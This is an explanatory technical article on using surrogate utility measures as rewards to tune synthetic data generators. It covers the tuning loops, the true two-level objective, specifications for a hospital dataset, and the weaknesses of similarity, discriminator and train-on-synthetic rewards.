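# Surrogate utility measures as rewards for synthetic data generators

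## Data generators, their true objectives and surrogate rewards

A data generator is a model that produces synthetic records, texts or tasks, usually to train another model. The term covers both a small neural network that imitates the rows of a spreadsheet and a large language model that writes exam questions.

A hospital may want outside researchers to study its patients, but privacy rules make it hard to share the real records. Instead, the hospital can fit a generator to those records and release artificial patients whose ages, drug doses and outcomes follow roughly the same patterns as the real ones. The researchers then fit their own models to the artificial patients. Clinical trials are a natural use for this method, since a trial can take several years and may enrol only a few dozen people. *SynRL* (Das, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tuned generators for clinical trial data.

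In the other typical case, a language model writes exercises and a second model trains on them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used two copies of one small Llama model, one to write mathematics problems and the other to practise on them. The aim was to make progress on competition problems that the original model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model that trains on generated data is the downstream learner; papers also call it the student, the solver or the target model.

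Generators are ordinarily trained to imitate real data, but realistic data aren't always useful. A table of synthetic patient records can look right and still lead a researcher to a wrong answer, and a mathematics problem can read like one from a textbook and teach nothing. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) gives worked examples of the reverse, in which synthetic data serve a learner perfectly well although their distribution differs a lot from the real one. Someone who cares about usefulness therefore has a reason to tune the generator for it.

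### The tuning loop

The generator produces a batch of outputs, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. An update rule then changes the generator's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated generator produces a new batch, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a language model with 7 billion parameters to generate training data. This generator reads a short passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on the list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the copy's accuracy is the reward. The generator writes five lists for each passage, and the researchers fine-tune it on the best list for each. After two rounds, copies trained on the generator's lists reached 47.0% accuracy,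 against 39.7% with lists from the untuned generator.

Keeping the winners is about the simplest update there is. Most work uses some form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score: nobody has to supply an example of a perfect output, only a way to score the outputs that turn up. In the basic method, the policy gradient, the update moves the generator's parameters in the direction

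E[ r(x) · ∇ log π(x) ]

where x is an output, r(x) its reward and π(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The gradient ∇ points toward parameters that make x more likely, so a large reward means a large push that way. Group-based versions score several outputs for the same prompt and push according to the difference from the group's average. If four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last becomes more likely, the first less likely, and the middle two get no push. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses this scheme for a generator that writes rubrics, which a second model follows when it writes question-and-answer pairs.

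The formula uses only the value of r(x), not its derivative, so almost any procedure that returns a number can serve as a reward. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) lists this flexibility as an advantage. The paper bases its own reward on a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real records from synthetic ones, and proposes rewards for privacy or utility as future work.

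In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the trainer takes two outputs for the same prompt, marks one as preferred, and raises its probability relative to the other, using an earlier copy of the model as the baseline. People often choose the preferred output when the model is a chatbot, but for a data generator the trainer can compare the utility scores of two synthetic records and prefer the one with the higher score. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it can work from a fixed collection of pairs, but its standard form ignores the size of the difference between the two scores.

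Either way, the trainer usually wants to stop the generator from wandering too far. The reference generator is the generator as it was before reward training, and a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) subtracts a cost from the reward of each output x:

β · log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

Here π_ref is the reference generator and β sets the penalty's weight. If the tuned generator produces some record ten times as often as the reference did, the penalty for that record is 2.3β. The logarithm, averaged over everything the tuned generator produces, is the KL divergence between the two models. *OpenSIR* (2025), in which a single model both writes and solves problems, measures the divergence from the model before training. DPO has no separate penalty term, but its comparison with the earlier copy serves the same purpose. The penalty only keeps the generator close to a starting point that presumably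 produced sensible output, and doesn't measure whether the data are useful.

### The true objective

The loop needs something to maximise. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, write the objective in a form general enough for both the hospital and the exercise writer:

max over π of E[ Φ( A(D) ) ], with D drawn from π

π is the generator, and D is a dataset that it produces, say a thousand artificial patients or a set of 64 problems. A is an entire training procedure. It takes in a dataset and gives back a trained downstream learner, so it includes the choice of model, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Φ (phi) takes the trained learner and returns one number for the outcome that somebody cares about, such as accuracy on real patients. E is the expected value: the generator is random and gives a different dataset each time,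 so what counts is the average. If a researcher fits a regression to the hospital's data, A is the regression and Φ might measure how close its estimate comes to the estimate from the real files.

This is a two-level problem, since every evaluation of the outer objective contains a complete inner optimisation. The idea is older than language-model generators. In *AutoSimulate* (2020), the generator is a simulator that renders images. The inner loop trains a model on these images, and the outer loop adjusts the simulator's settings using the model's loss on a validation set of real data. *A supervised generative optimization approach for tabular data* (2023) similarly searches for the generator hyperparameters (settings fixed before its training begins) that give the best downstream performance. A search over a handful of settings may need only relatively few inner trainings, but reinforcement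 learning on all the parameters of a language model needs new rewards at every step.

### Why trainers rarely compute it

The obvious obstacle is compute, because each value of Φ(A(D)) requires a full training run. Zweiger and colleagues shortened each run to 30–45 seconds by training small add-on weights on one passage at a time. One round still takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs, since it covers 50 passages with five lists each and three training runs per list, or 750 runs in total. These runs produce 250 averaged scores, and the generator trains on the 50 winning lists. Old scores are also of little use in later rounds, because the generator and the learner are the same model here, and a list that helped an earlier version may not help the current one.

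*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that the reward in this same design also cannot be differentiated with respect to the generator's current parameters, because it depends on the learner's weights after training. That study scored 750 outputs per round on the same 50 passages.

Φ(A(D)) is a single number for a whole dataset, so it doesn't show which examples were useful. When Sundaram and colleagues train a learner on 64 problems, all 64 receive the same reward, so each problem's reward depends on the rest of the batch as well as its own quality. Averaging over many batches can perhaps correct for this with 64 items, but for a hospital dataset of 5,000 patients, the update would have to spread one number over 5,000 records. Thrush and colleagues estimate that the direct approach could in principle require thousands of times more resources than a usual reinforcement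 learning problem for language models. They designed their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, to replace the single number with one reward per example.

The number is also noisy, because results differ when the same learner is trained twice on the same data, and differ more when the data is regenerated. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that training on a single synthetic dataset gives high variance in the resulting model, and gets better results on real data by training one model on each of several synthetic datasets and averaging their predictions. Inside a tuning loop, the standard remedy is to repeat the measurement. Sundaram and colleagues average four trainings per dataset, which quadruples the training compute and, if the runs are independent, halves the random error from training. A full run of their method with a 3-billion-parameter learner used 32 GPUs for 48–60 hours,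 or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

All this assumes that somebody can measure Φ, which is doubtful for the hospital. The benefit of releasing data may show up years later, in studies that the hospital never hears about. An outside contractor who tunes the generator may have no access to the real records needed to test it, because the privacy rules that made synthetic data attractive also restrict those records. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* points out that the usefulness of a synthetic dataset depends on the learning task, and the hospital cannot list the analyses that strangers will run. A and Φ are then unknown, and more computing power cannot determine them.

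### The chain of substitutions

So the trainer puts something cheaper in the place of the true objective, a surrogate utility, and usually does so several times over. For the hospital the chain might run like this:

1. The user's outcome is that researchers draw the same conclusions from the artificial patients as they would have drawn from the real ones.
2. Since nobody can score that, the hospital picks one task, such as predicting which patients die. It trains a model on synthetic records and tests it on real ones. Any pattern that has no bearing on death, a side effect of a drug for instance, drops out of the score.
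3. Training the researchers' preferred model again and again is slow, so a cheap model takes its place, perhaps one that predicts each patient's fate from the most similar records. Data that suit the cheap model need not suit the other.
4. The score still belongs to the whole dataset, and the update works better with a score for each record. Some formula therefore divides the credit. A record's share depends on its company: a rare case is worth a lot when it is the only one of its kind and much less when there are fifty copies.
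5. The reward adds further terms to the record's score, such as a penalty for straying from the real data or from the reference generator. The generator can now raise its reward without making any record more useful, simply by reducing a penalty.

Das and colleagues build their reward for trial records in much the same way. Each step replaces one quantity with another for a sensible reason, but the new quantity can rise while the previous one stays the same.

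Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, want to generate tasks that are useful for training a given solver. They use difficulty as a surrogate for usefulness: a mathematics or coding task counts as good if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring this is too slow for software engineering, where one attempt can take tens of minutes, so they add a second surrogate, a small classifier that predicts whether a task falls in the right range from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator. The reward is the classifier's raw output for valid tasks and a fixed penalty for invalid ones. For their core evaluation, they run the solver itself on newly generated tasks. This checks the classifier's predictions against measured difficulty, but it does not test whether tasks of that difficulty make the solver better.

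Even compute-intensive methods substitute a surrogate for the true objective. Sundaram and colleagues reward their generator with the measured improvement of a real learner on real problems, which is about as close to Φ(A(D)) as any method gets. But the learner used to compute the reward at first trains for only ten updates, while the fresh learners in the final evaluation train for up to 1,500 steps. Zweiger and colleagues reward their generator for lists that help a model absorb one passage. They also test the tuned generator on a task closer to practical use, absorbing 200 passages at once, where it scores 43.8% against 41.0% for the untuned one. That lead of 2.8 percentage points is down from 7.3 with single passages. The two tests also differ in the amount of data per passage, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the shrinkage comes from rewarding the narrower task.

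Sundaram and colleagues call proxy rewards a "pragmatic simplification" because they spare the trainer the two-level problem, and suggest more efficient proxies as a direction for further work. Two years earlier, Das and colleagues had ended *SynRL* by leaving open whether surrogate utility measurements are feasible for aligning synthetic data generation, that is, for bringing the generator's output into line with what its user needs. To be feasible, a surrogate must be quick to compute, which is the easier requirement, and Φ(A(D)) must rise when the surrogate rises and keep doing so throughout tuning. A check made before tuning cannot establish this second requirement, because it covers only data from the reference generator, and tuning is meant to change what the generator produces.

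## Stating the outcome the data must serve

Before choosing a surrogate, the trainer has to write down the outcome it will stand in for. For the hospital, that means naming the people who will use the artificial patients, the analysis they will run, the model they will fit, and what would count as harm. "Useful for research" specifies none of these. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) separates three purposes: sharing data so that outsiders can replicate an analysis of private records, adding synthetic records to a training set to improve a model, and adding them to a dataset to reduce the variance of a statistical estimate. Each purpose gives a different Φ. Replication succeeds if the outsider's estimate agrees with the one from the real files. A batch containing only rare cases would fail that test badly, but it might still improve a model whose training set lacks such cases.

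Synthetic data can be less accurate for some uses. For example, the organiser of a prediction contest may only need to rank the entries correctly, and *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* shows that the ranking can be correct even with poor synthetic data if the gap in performance between the competing models is large enough.

The statement should also name the learner. The same paper proves, for yes-or-no outcomes, that a wrong mix of patients does no harm if the learner is flexible enough to express the best possible rule and has enough records. The synthetic data only need to have the same more likely outcome as the real data for every type of patient. The mix does matter for a less flexible learner, such as one that draws a straight boundary where the true one curves, because it can't fit every type of patient and favours those most common in the synthetic data.

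### One quantity to maximise, the rest above a floor

The list of harms usually produces requirements that nobody wants to maximise. The hospital wants enough privacy, enough resemblance to real patients and tolerable results for rare groups, and past that point it would rather have more useful data. The natural form is a constrained problem:

maximise E[ Φ( A(D) ) ] subject to g_j(D) ≥ c_j for each requirement j

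Here g_j measures a requirement and c_j is its floor. A single summed reward is easier to train on but permits trade-offs the hospital would refuse. Suppose the reward is overall accuracy plus 0.2 times accuracy for a rare group. A change that raises overall accuracy by 3 points and lowers the rare group's accuracy by 10 points increases the reward by 1. A floor on the rare group's accuracy would rule out this change.

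One experiment suggests that fidelity is risky to maximise. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, simulated a disease in which a therapy cuts the odds of death by about 39%. They tuned CTGAN, a neural generator for tables, to maximise a similarity score that compares real and synthetic data one column at a time. With 5,000 patients, the tuned version scored 0.988 out of 1, against 0.933 for the default version. The default version's data exaggerated the effect of the therapy by 24% on average, while in the tuned version's data the effect had vanished. The researchers suggest that the score itself may be to blame, since it doesn't measure relationships between columns. The two versions also ran on different software with different network settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a generator can score very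 well on fidelity and still lose the relationship a clinical researcher would look for.

For privacy, the usual formal floor is differential privacy. A procedure M that takes in real records and returns an output is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two real datasets R and R′ that differ in one person's record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr( M(R) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(R′) ∈ O ) + δ

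One patient's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and 7.4 times when ε = 2, apart from the small allowance δ. Procedures meet this condition by adding noise, which can affect unusual patients most, so a strict privacy requirement makes it harder to meet a minimum standard for rare groups. The hospital should decide how to balance the two before tuning starts, because tuning will otherwise favour whichever balance raises the reward.

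### Prediction and inference

Predictive utility means that a model trained on the synthetic data makes good predictions for real cases. Inferential utility means that the data give valid estimates of population quantities and of how uncertain those estimates are. A small constructed example shows that data can have one without the other.

Suppose 500 of the hospital's patients test positive for a biomarker and 500 test negative. In the wider population, 70% of positive and 20% of negative patients develop a complication. The generator copies the two complication rates from the hospital's files and draws 5,000 artificial patients for each test result at those rates.

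A classifier trained on these patients learns to predict a complication after a positive test and none after a negative one. These are the best predictions possible with this information, and they are correct for 75% of real patients if both test results are equally common. The rate in the files may differ from the true 70% by a few points, but the predictions change only if it falls below 50%, which is almost ten standard errors away.

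Suppose a researcher uses the same data to estimate the complication rate among positive patients. The textbook 95% confidence interval from 5,000 patients is ±1.3 percentage points. But all the information about this rate comes from 500 real patients, who would give an interval of ±4.0 points. The random draw of artificial patients adds a little more noise, so the correct interval is ±4.2 points. The textbook interval contains the true rate only about 45% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would reject the true rate about 55% of the time. Generating more patients makes the textbook interval miss the true rate more often, because the interval shrinks while the information stays the same.

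Decruyenaere and colleagues derive the general correction. With n real and m synthetic records, the estimate's variance has one part from the original sample and another from the synthetic draw, and its standard error is about

σ · √( 1/m + 1/n )

If an analyst treats the synthetic records as real, the reported standard error is σ/√m, which is too small by a factor of √(1 + m/n). The factor is 3.3 in the example and 1.4 even when there are as many synthetic records as real ones. In the second case, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. The derivation assumes that the generator uses a correct statistical model, chosen in advance, and that the estimator's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

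To test this on real data, the researchers treated 45,222 people from a census dataset as the whole population and drew 200 samples of 5,000. From each sample they made two synthetic datasets of the same size, one with Synthpop, a package that models the columns one after another, and one with CTGAN at its default settings. They counted how often 95% intervals contained the population value.

| Quantity | Real sample | Synthpop | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN | CTGAN, corrected |
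|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 95.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | 98.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's result for mean age almost exactly matches the formula's. The formula's assumptions hold for age because it was the first column, which Synthpop fills by resampling real ages. They hold less well for income, which Synthpop models from all the other columns, partly with decision trees.

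CTGAN fails by much more, and for a different reason. Its estimates of mean age were only 1.6% off on average, but they varied so much from one trained generator to the next that their true spread was about 16 times the reported standard error. More real data may not fix this. In the simulated disease, default CTGAN's reported standard error for mean age was 66% too small with 50 patients and 96% too small with 5,000, because the true spread hardly shrank as the sample grew.

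The same kind of generator harms classifiers less. *Synthetic data, real errors* trained neural-network classifiers on CTGAN output for six datasets, including the same census data, and tested them on real records. Classifiers trained on a single synthetic dataset often scored only a few percent below those trained on the real data. The two studies used different set-ups, so the comparison is only suggestive. Part of the loss again came from variation between generators. The paper's averaging method nearly closed the gap with 20 generators, while averaging 20 classifiers trained on one synthetic dataset didn't do as well. The method's gains were largest for minority classes and sparsely populated regions of the data, which is another reason to set a separate floor for rare groups.

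Users who only want predictions can still be misled if they test their models on synthetic data. In the same paper, CTGANs of different depths generated synthetic prostate cancer records, and a classifier was trained on each set. Accuracy on real patients was about the same at every depth, but accuracy on held-out synthetic patients was far too optimistic and strongly favoured the deeper generators. An outside researcher without real records would see only the synthetic-patient results.

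The hospital therefore needs separate entries for prediction and inference. In the biomarker example, a reward based on classification accuracy could reach its maximum while still leaving the interval three times too narrow. Tuning can't supply the missing information either, so valid inference also depends on what the analyst does with the data. *Synthetic Data* (2022), an overview of the field, notes that hypothesis tests are necessarily weaker on synthetic data and that analysts need to adjust their significance levels. Decruyenaere and colleagues advise data holders to find out which analysis users will run and, if it is inference, to use a parametric generator, because the correction is proven only for that type. In their simulation, however, a statistical generator that sorted age into bins shrank the effect of age on death by 58% even with 5,000 patients, and the correction can't remove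 that bias because it only widens the interval.

### When the users are unknown

A hospital that publishes its data openly cannot name the learner. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* handles this by taking the worst case over all of them. Let F be a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and R(f) the share of real patients that a classifier f gets wrong. The worst-case utility, which is really a loss, is

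Ū = sup over F of [ R(f̃_F) − R(f_F) ]

where f_F is the best classifier in F for the real distribution and f̃_F the best one for the synthetic distribution. The paper proves that

Ū ≤ 2 · TV + C · ( d + d^((2γ+2)/(γ+2)) )

TV is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic feature distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of patients. The label discrepancy d is the root-mean-square difference, over real patients, between the true probability of the outcome and its probability in the synthetic data. C is a constant.

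The exponent γ comes from an assumption about noise. Under both the real and the synthetic labelling, the share of real patients whose probability of the outcome lies within t of one half must be at most a constant times t raised to some power. Each labelling has its own power, and γ is the larger of the two. A high γ means that few patients have a probability near one half, where a small labelling error can reverse their classification.

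If the synthetic features and labels are both nearly right, no choice of classifier can lead to a large loss of accuracy. But the guarantee is useful only when the match is very close. A total variation distance of 0.05 already allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and at 0.5 the bound rules nothing out, since no error rate exceeds 100%. The theorem shows that C exists but doesn't give its value, so the hospital can't calculate the bound for its own data.

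The worst case also covers only classifiers for one fixed yes-or-no outcome. A bound for predicting deaths does not apply to predicting infections, which needs a new bound, or to computing confidence intervals. Because R is an average over all patients, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of patients and add at most one percentage point to the loss. The bound compares the best classifiers in each class, so it does not include the additional error from training on a limited sample.

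A further theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, which shrinks with more real data, for a generator that produces features with an adversarial network and labels with a second network. It assumes the generator can match the real features exactly. The rate depends on the number of features and on how smooth the real distribution and the outcome probabilities are. With ten features and a smoothness of 2 for both, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/7), ignoring logarithmic terms, where n is the number of real patient records. Halving the bound therefore takes 128 times as many records, or 640,000 for a hospital that has 5,000.

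Both terms of the bound measure fidelity. If the hospital doesn't know who will use the data, it goes back to imitating the whole distribution, and tuning the generator for any particular use may move it away from that distribution. Naming even a few likely analyses seems more practical than trying to protect every possible one.

### Reweighting towards selected measures

If users can list the statistics they need, the hospital may not have to retrain the generator. Wang, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2023), in *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures*, take a finished synthetic dataset and change how often each record appears. They solve

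minimise KL( P_post ‖ P_syn ) subject to | q_k(P_post) − a_k | ≤ γ for every selected measure k

P_syn is the distribution of the original synthetic records and P_post the reweighted one. Each q_k is an average over records, such as mean age, and a_k is its value in the real data with privacy noise added. The tolerance γ (unrelated to the exponent above) was 0.00001 in the experiments. So the selected measures act as constraints, and the method changes the data as little as it can while meeting them. The solution gives each record x a weight proportional to

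exp( − Σ λ_k · ( q_k(x) − a_k ) )

with one number λ_k to find for each measure. That makes it cheap: a dataset with 307,511 records and 104 columns took about four minutes.

Measuring the real values a_k uses privacy budget. A generator with budget ε followed by measurements with budget ε_post uses ε + ε_post in total. The same accounting applies to any reward computed from the real records during tuning. For a fair test, the researchers compared generators that used the whole budget of ε = 2 with generators that used 1 and left 1 for the reweighting. They tested four private generators on four public datasets and selected the means and pairwise products of the five columns most correlated with the prediction target.

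Reweighting cut the error in the correlations in all 16 combinations, by between 10% and 83%. Its effect on prediction was less consistent, as measured by the F1 score on real records (where 1 is perfect) of a logistic regression trained on each synthetic dataset. For one weak generator on the mushroom dataset, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for real training data. For the strongest generator, F1 was already close to the real-data score on most of the datasets and barely changed. On the dataset with 104 columns, F1 stayed at 0.19 even though the correlation error fell by 57% and training on real data gave an F1 of 0.24.

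Reweighting can worsen measures that the user didn't select. Suppose half of the real patients are women and 22% of all patients smoke. The synthetic data contain 40% women, of whom 10% smoke, and 60% men, of whom 30% smoke, so the overall smoking rate happens to be correct at 22%. If the user selects the share of women, the method raises it to 50%, and the smoking rate drops to 20%. Wang and colleagues checked some unselected properties. The average similarity of single columns held steady or improved, and F1 never fell. But a relationship among three columns could deteriorate without affecting either check. Reweighting also can't add patients with a rare disease if the generator produced none.

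### A specification for one patient dataset

The following specification is for a hypothetical hospital with 8,000 heart failure patients, about a quarter of whom return within 30 days of discharge. The hospital sets every entry in the specification before tuning begins.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Users | Two university groups without access to the real records |
| Analysis | Predict whether a patient returns within 30 days, from 12 variables known at discharge |
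| Learner | Logistic regression, with boosted decision trees as a check |
| Outcome to maximise | AUC on real patients: the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen returning patient above a non-returning one, averaged over five synthetic datasets |
| Condition for release | AUC no more than 0.03 below that of the same model trained on real records |
| Harms | Underestimated risk for patients with severe kidney disease; a published drug effect that is absent from the real files; exposure of a patient |
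| Privacy floor | ε of at most 2 and δ of at most one in a million, counting generator training and every reward or stopping query |
| Rare-group floor | For patients with severe kidney disease (6% of the total), average predicted risk within 10 percentage points of the observed rate |
| Fidelity floor | No impossible records, such as a discharge before admission; pairwise correlations within 0.1 of the real ones |
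| Excluded use | Confidence intervals and p-values from synthetic records; the groups send their code to the hospital, which runs it on the real files |
| Working data | 5,000 patients to train the generator, 1,000 to compute rewards, 500 to decide when to stop |
| Audit set | The remaining 1,500 patients, set aside at random before training and opened once, after tuning ends |

The specification excludes inference because the hospital has no proven standard error for a generator tuned in this way. The floor for kidney patients looks loose because the audit set will contain only about 90 of them, and a rate near 25% measured on 90 people has a margin of error of about 9 points. The hospital could move more kidney patients into the audit set and tighten the floor, but the generator would then have fewer to learn from.

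## Surrogates that score a whole dataset

The heart failure specification sets aside 1,000 real patients for computing rewards but does not specify what to compute on them. The scores that require the least computation compare the synthetic table with the real one without training a model.

### Column and correlation similarity

A column score compares the tables one variable at a time. If a share p_i of real patients and a share q_i of synthetic patients fall into category i, the Hellinger distance for that column is

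H = √( ½ · Σ ( √p_i − √q_i )² )

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* uses it partly because it works for both numbers and categories. A correlation score is the average absolute difference between the two tables' correlations across all pairs of columns.

Both scores take seconds to compute. They need only summary statistics of the real data, so the hospital could release those statistics once, with noise added for privacy, and reuse them for every reward without further privacy loss.

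Column scores ignore relationships between columns, as in the CTGAN experiment, and stay perfect even if each column of the real table is shuffled separately. A correlation score detects the shuffling but weights all pairs of variables equally. The hospital's 12 variables and the readmission outcome form 78 pairs, of which only 12 involve readmission. A generator can raise its average score by improving the other 66 pairs while those 12 get worse.

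Some relationships among columns don't appear in any pair of them. Suppose that half of the patients take drug A and half take drug B, independently, and that patients return if and only if they take exactly one of the drugs. All three pairwise correlations are zero, so a generator that fills the three columns with independent coin flips gets a perfect score on columns and correlations. But a model trained on its output predicts no better than chance, while a decision tree trained on the real records would always be right.

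Broader scores compare all columns at once. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function that measures how similar two records are. It adds the average similarity among real records to the average among synthetic records, then subtracts twice the average between the two groups. The multivariate Hellinger distance fits a Gaussian copula to each table and measures the distance between the two fits. A Gaussian copula keeps each column's own distribution but links the columns only through pairwise correlations, so this score would miss the two-drug pattern as well.

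### Telling real from synthetic

A discriminator is a classifier that separates real from synthetic records using any difference it can learn. If it misclassifies a share E of a balanced mix of the two, the proxy A-distance is 1 − 2E, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Another discriminator score, the propensity mean squared error, averages the squared difference between 0.5 and the predicted probability that a record is real. Each score requires training one classifier but needs no outcome labels. While tuning the generator, the trainer has to keep retraining the discriminator, because it learned to detect the mistakes of an earlier version.

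The score reflects how easy a difference is to detect, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Suppose the generator leaves out all patients with severe kidney disease, who make up 6% of the hospital's patients, and gets everyone else right. Even the best possible discriminator is then correct only 53% of the time, for an A-distance of 0.06. Now suppose the generator gets all patients right but writes ages with decimals, while the real files use whole years. The A-distance is close to 1, although the decimals hardly affect a readmission model. Rounding the ages would fix the second generator's score but do almost nothing for the user.

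### Training on synthetic, testing on real

The TSTR score (train on synthetic, test on real) measures how well a model fitted to the synthetic data performs on real records. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, report that the idea was invented independently at least four times. If the hospital runs it with the university groups' own regression, TSTR is the specified outcome itself, measured on working data. It becomes a surrogate when the learner, the task or the patients differ from those in the specification.

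TSTR needs labelled real records and a new training run for each score. Training a logistic regression on a few thousand patients takes little compute. For an image classifier in 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals put the training run at about $15 and ten hours, or $85 and 45 minutes on faster hardware.

Ravuri and Vinyals also list ways in which a poor generator can score well:

- It can copy its training records, which gives the same score as the real data and no privacy.
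- It can mix good records with noise that resembles no real case. A flexible classifier learns the right labels for real cases and never has to use what it learned from the noise.
- It can produce data that leave the classifier barely confident. Accuracy counts a correct answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with certainty. Ravuri and Vinyals tried a measure that takes confidence into account but found little practical benefit.

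TSTR also covers only the chosen task and, as in the biomarker example, doesn't check confidence intervals.

Some researchers run the test in reverse, training on real records and testing on synthetic ones. A generator could raise this score by producing only clear-cut cases, so a higher value isn't always better. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation*, classifiers trained on real data from a diabetes study reached an AUC of 0.901 on the output of a diffusion model (a generator that learns to remove noise) but 0.870 on real test data. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting. An attack that tries to identify the people in the training data also worked better on the diffusion model than on the paper's own generator (AUC 0.601 versus 0.544).

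### RLSyn: a discriminator as the reward

That generator, RLSyn, is a network that turns random noise into a probability distribution for each column: a mean and a variance for a number, a single probability for a yes-or-no entry. It draws a record x from these distributions, and the reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that x is real. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, an ideal discriminator would return

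r(x) = p_real(x) / ( p_real(x) + p_syn(x) )

A type of patient that is twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data gets a reward of 1/3, and a type that is half as common gets 2/3. Comparing two whole datasets therefore gives each record its own reward, so the trainer doesn't have to divide one number among thousands of patients. Once the two distributions match, every record gets 1/2 and the rewards stop changing the generator, even if a different mix would be more useful.

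RLSyn updates the generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a cautious form of the policy gradient. The generator's network also predicts the reward, and the advantage A is the actual reward minus this prediction. The update maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the record's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2, a record with a positive advantage stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than before, which prevents sudden jumps. A small penalty keeps the averages of the numeric columns near the real ones, and a further term encourages variety. The discriminator then trains on real and newly generated records, and the cycle repeats.

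The researchers compared RLSyn with a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains its generator directly through the discriminator's gradients. The table gives the AUC of classifiers trained on each generator's output and tested on real data.

| Dataset and task | RLSyn | Diffusion model | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,746 hospital stays, death within a year | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.764 |
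| 4,537 daily records from a diabetes study, type 2 diabetes | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.747 |

The discriminator doesn't fully explain RLSyn's results, because the researchers chose RLSyn's hyperparameters by TSTR over 20 trials per dataset. They tuned the diffusion model the same way, but not the GAN on the hospital data. The results also show that correlation similarity and TSTR can be only loosely related. On the diabetes data, RLSyn's average correlation error was 76% larger than the diffusion model's, yet classifiers trained on the two models' synthetic data did equally well.

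### POPri: private feedback turned into preferences

A trainer can compute a similarity reward without ever holding the real data. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, wanted to train a small text-prediction model for mobile devices on text that has to stay on those devices. Their method, POPri, keeps a language model with 8 billion parameters on a central server and tunes it with scores from the devices. A typical round in their experiments works like this:

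1. The server prepares 1,800 prompts and generates ten texts for each. It sends the devices an embedding of each text, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Each device computes the average cosine similarity between each synthetic text and its own private texts. It limits the overall size of its list of 18,000 scores and adds noise for differential privacy.
3. The server receives only the combined scores and uses them to rank the ten texts for each prompt.
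4. DPO trains the generator to prefer the top text over the fifth. The tenth would differ too much from the private data to be informative, and noise could easily swap the first and second.

After the last round, the server trains the small model on newly generated text. Hou and colleagues simulated the devices, treating each abstract from a biology archive as one user. With ε = 1, the small model predicted the next token correctly 68.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.6% without any private data and 72.2% when trained on the real text without privacy protection, so POPri closed 69% of the gap between the two. An earlier method, which puts the best-scoring texts into the prompt and leaves the generator unchanged, reached 66.3%. On parliamentary speeches, POPri closed 48% of the gap. In the abstract of the conference version, Hou and colleagues report closing at most 58% of the gap, compared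 with 28% for earlier synthetic-data methods.

The similarity score has a weakness that follows from its formula. If all embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity is a dot product, so the score of a synthetic text s on a device with private texts e_1, …, e_m is

(1/m) · Σ ( s · e_i ) = s · ( (1/m) · Σ e_i )

The reward depends on the private embeddings only through their average. The text closest to that average scores highest, so a generator could maximise its reward by repeating that text.

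Hou and colleagues saw something like this in their experiments. They tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings. The distance between synthetic and held-out real text fell until round 7 of 20 and then rose, while the synthetic texts bunched together. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and suggest stopping early based on validation data, but the formula may also have contributed.

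They also tried a score that counts how many private texts have a given synthetic text as their nearest neighbour. This score should reward coverage better, but it worked much worse. Often none of the ten synthetic texts for a prompt was the nearest neighbour of any private text, so the noise determined which pair was chosen.

### ReTabSyn: preferences without a judge

In *ReTabSyn*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2026) build their preference pairs from real records, so they don't need to score the generator's output. Their generator is GPT-2, a small language model, which they first fine-tune to write table rows as text. For each training row, they make one pair in which the original row is preferred and a copy with one changed value is rejected. In 70% of pairs, the changed value is the prediction target, so a patient who returned becomes one who did not. In the rest, it is a feature that correlates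 strongly with another. They then use DPO to train the generator on these pairs, with the rest of the row as the prompt.

*Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* shows that a flexible learner can tolerate the wrong mix of patients if the labels are right, and the emphasis on the target follows from this result. Lin and colleagues argue that a generator with few records should use them to get the labels right.

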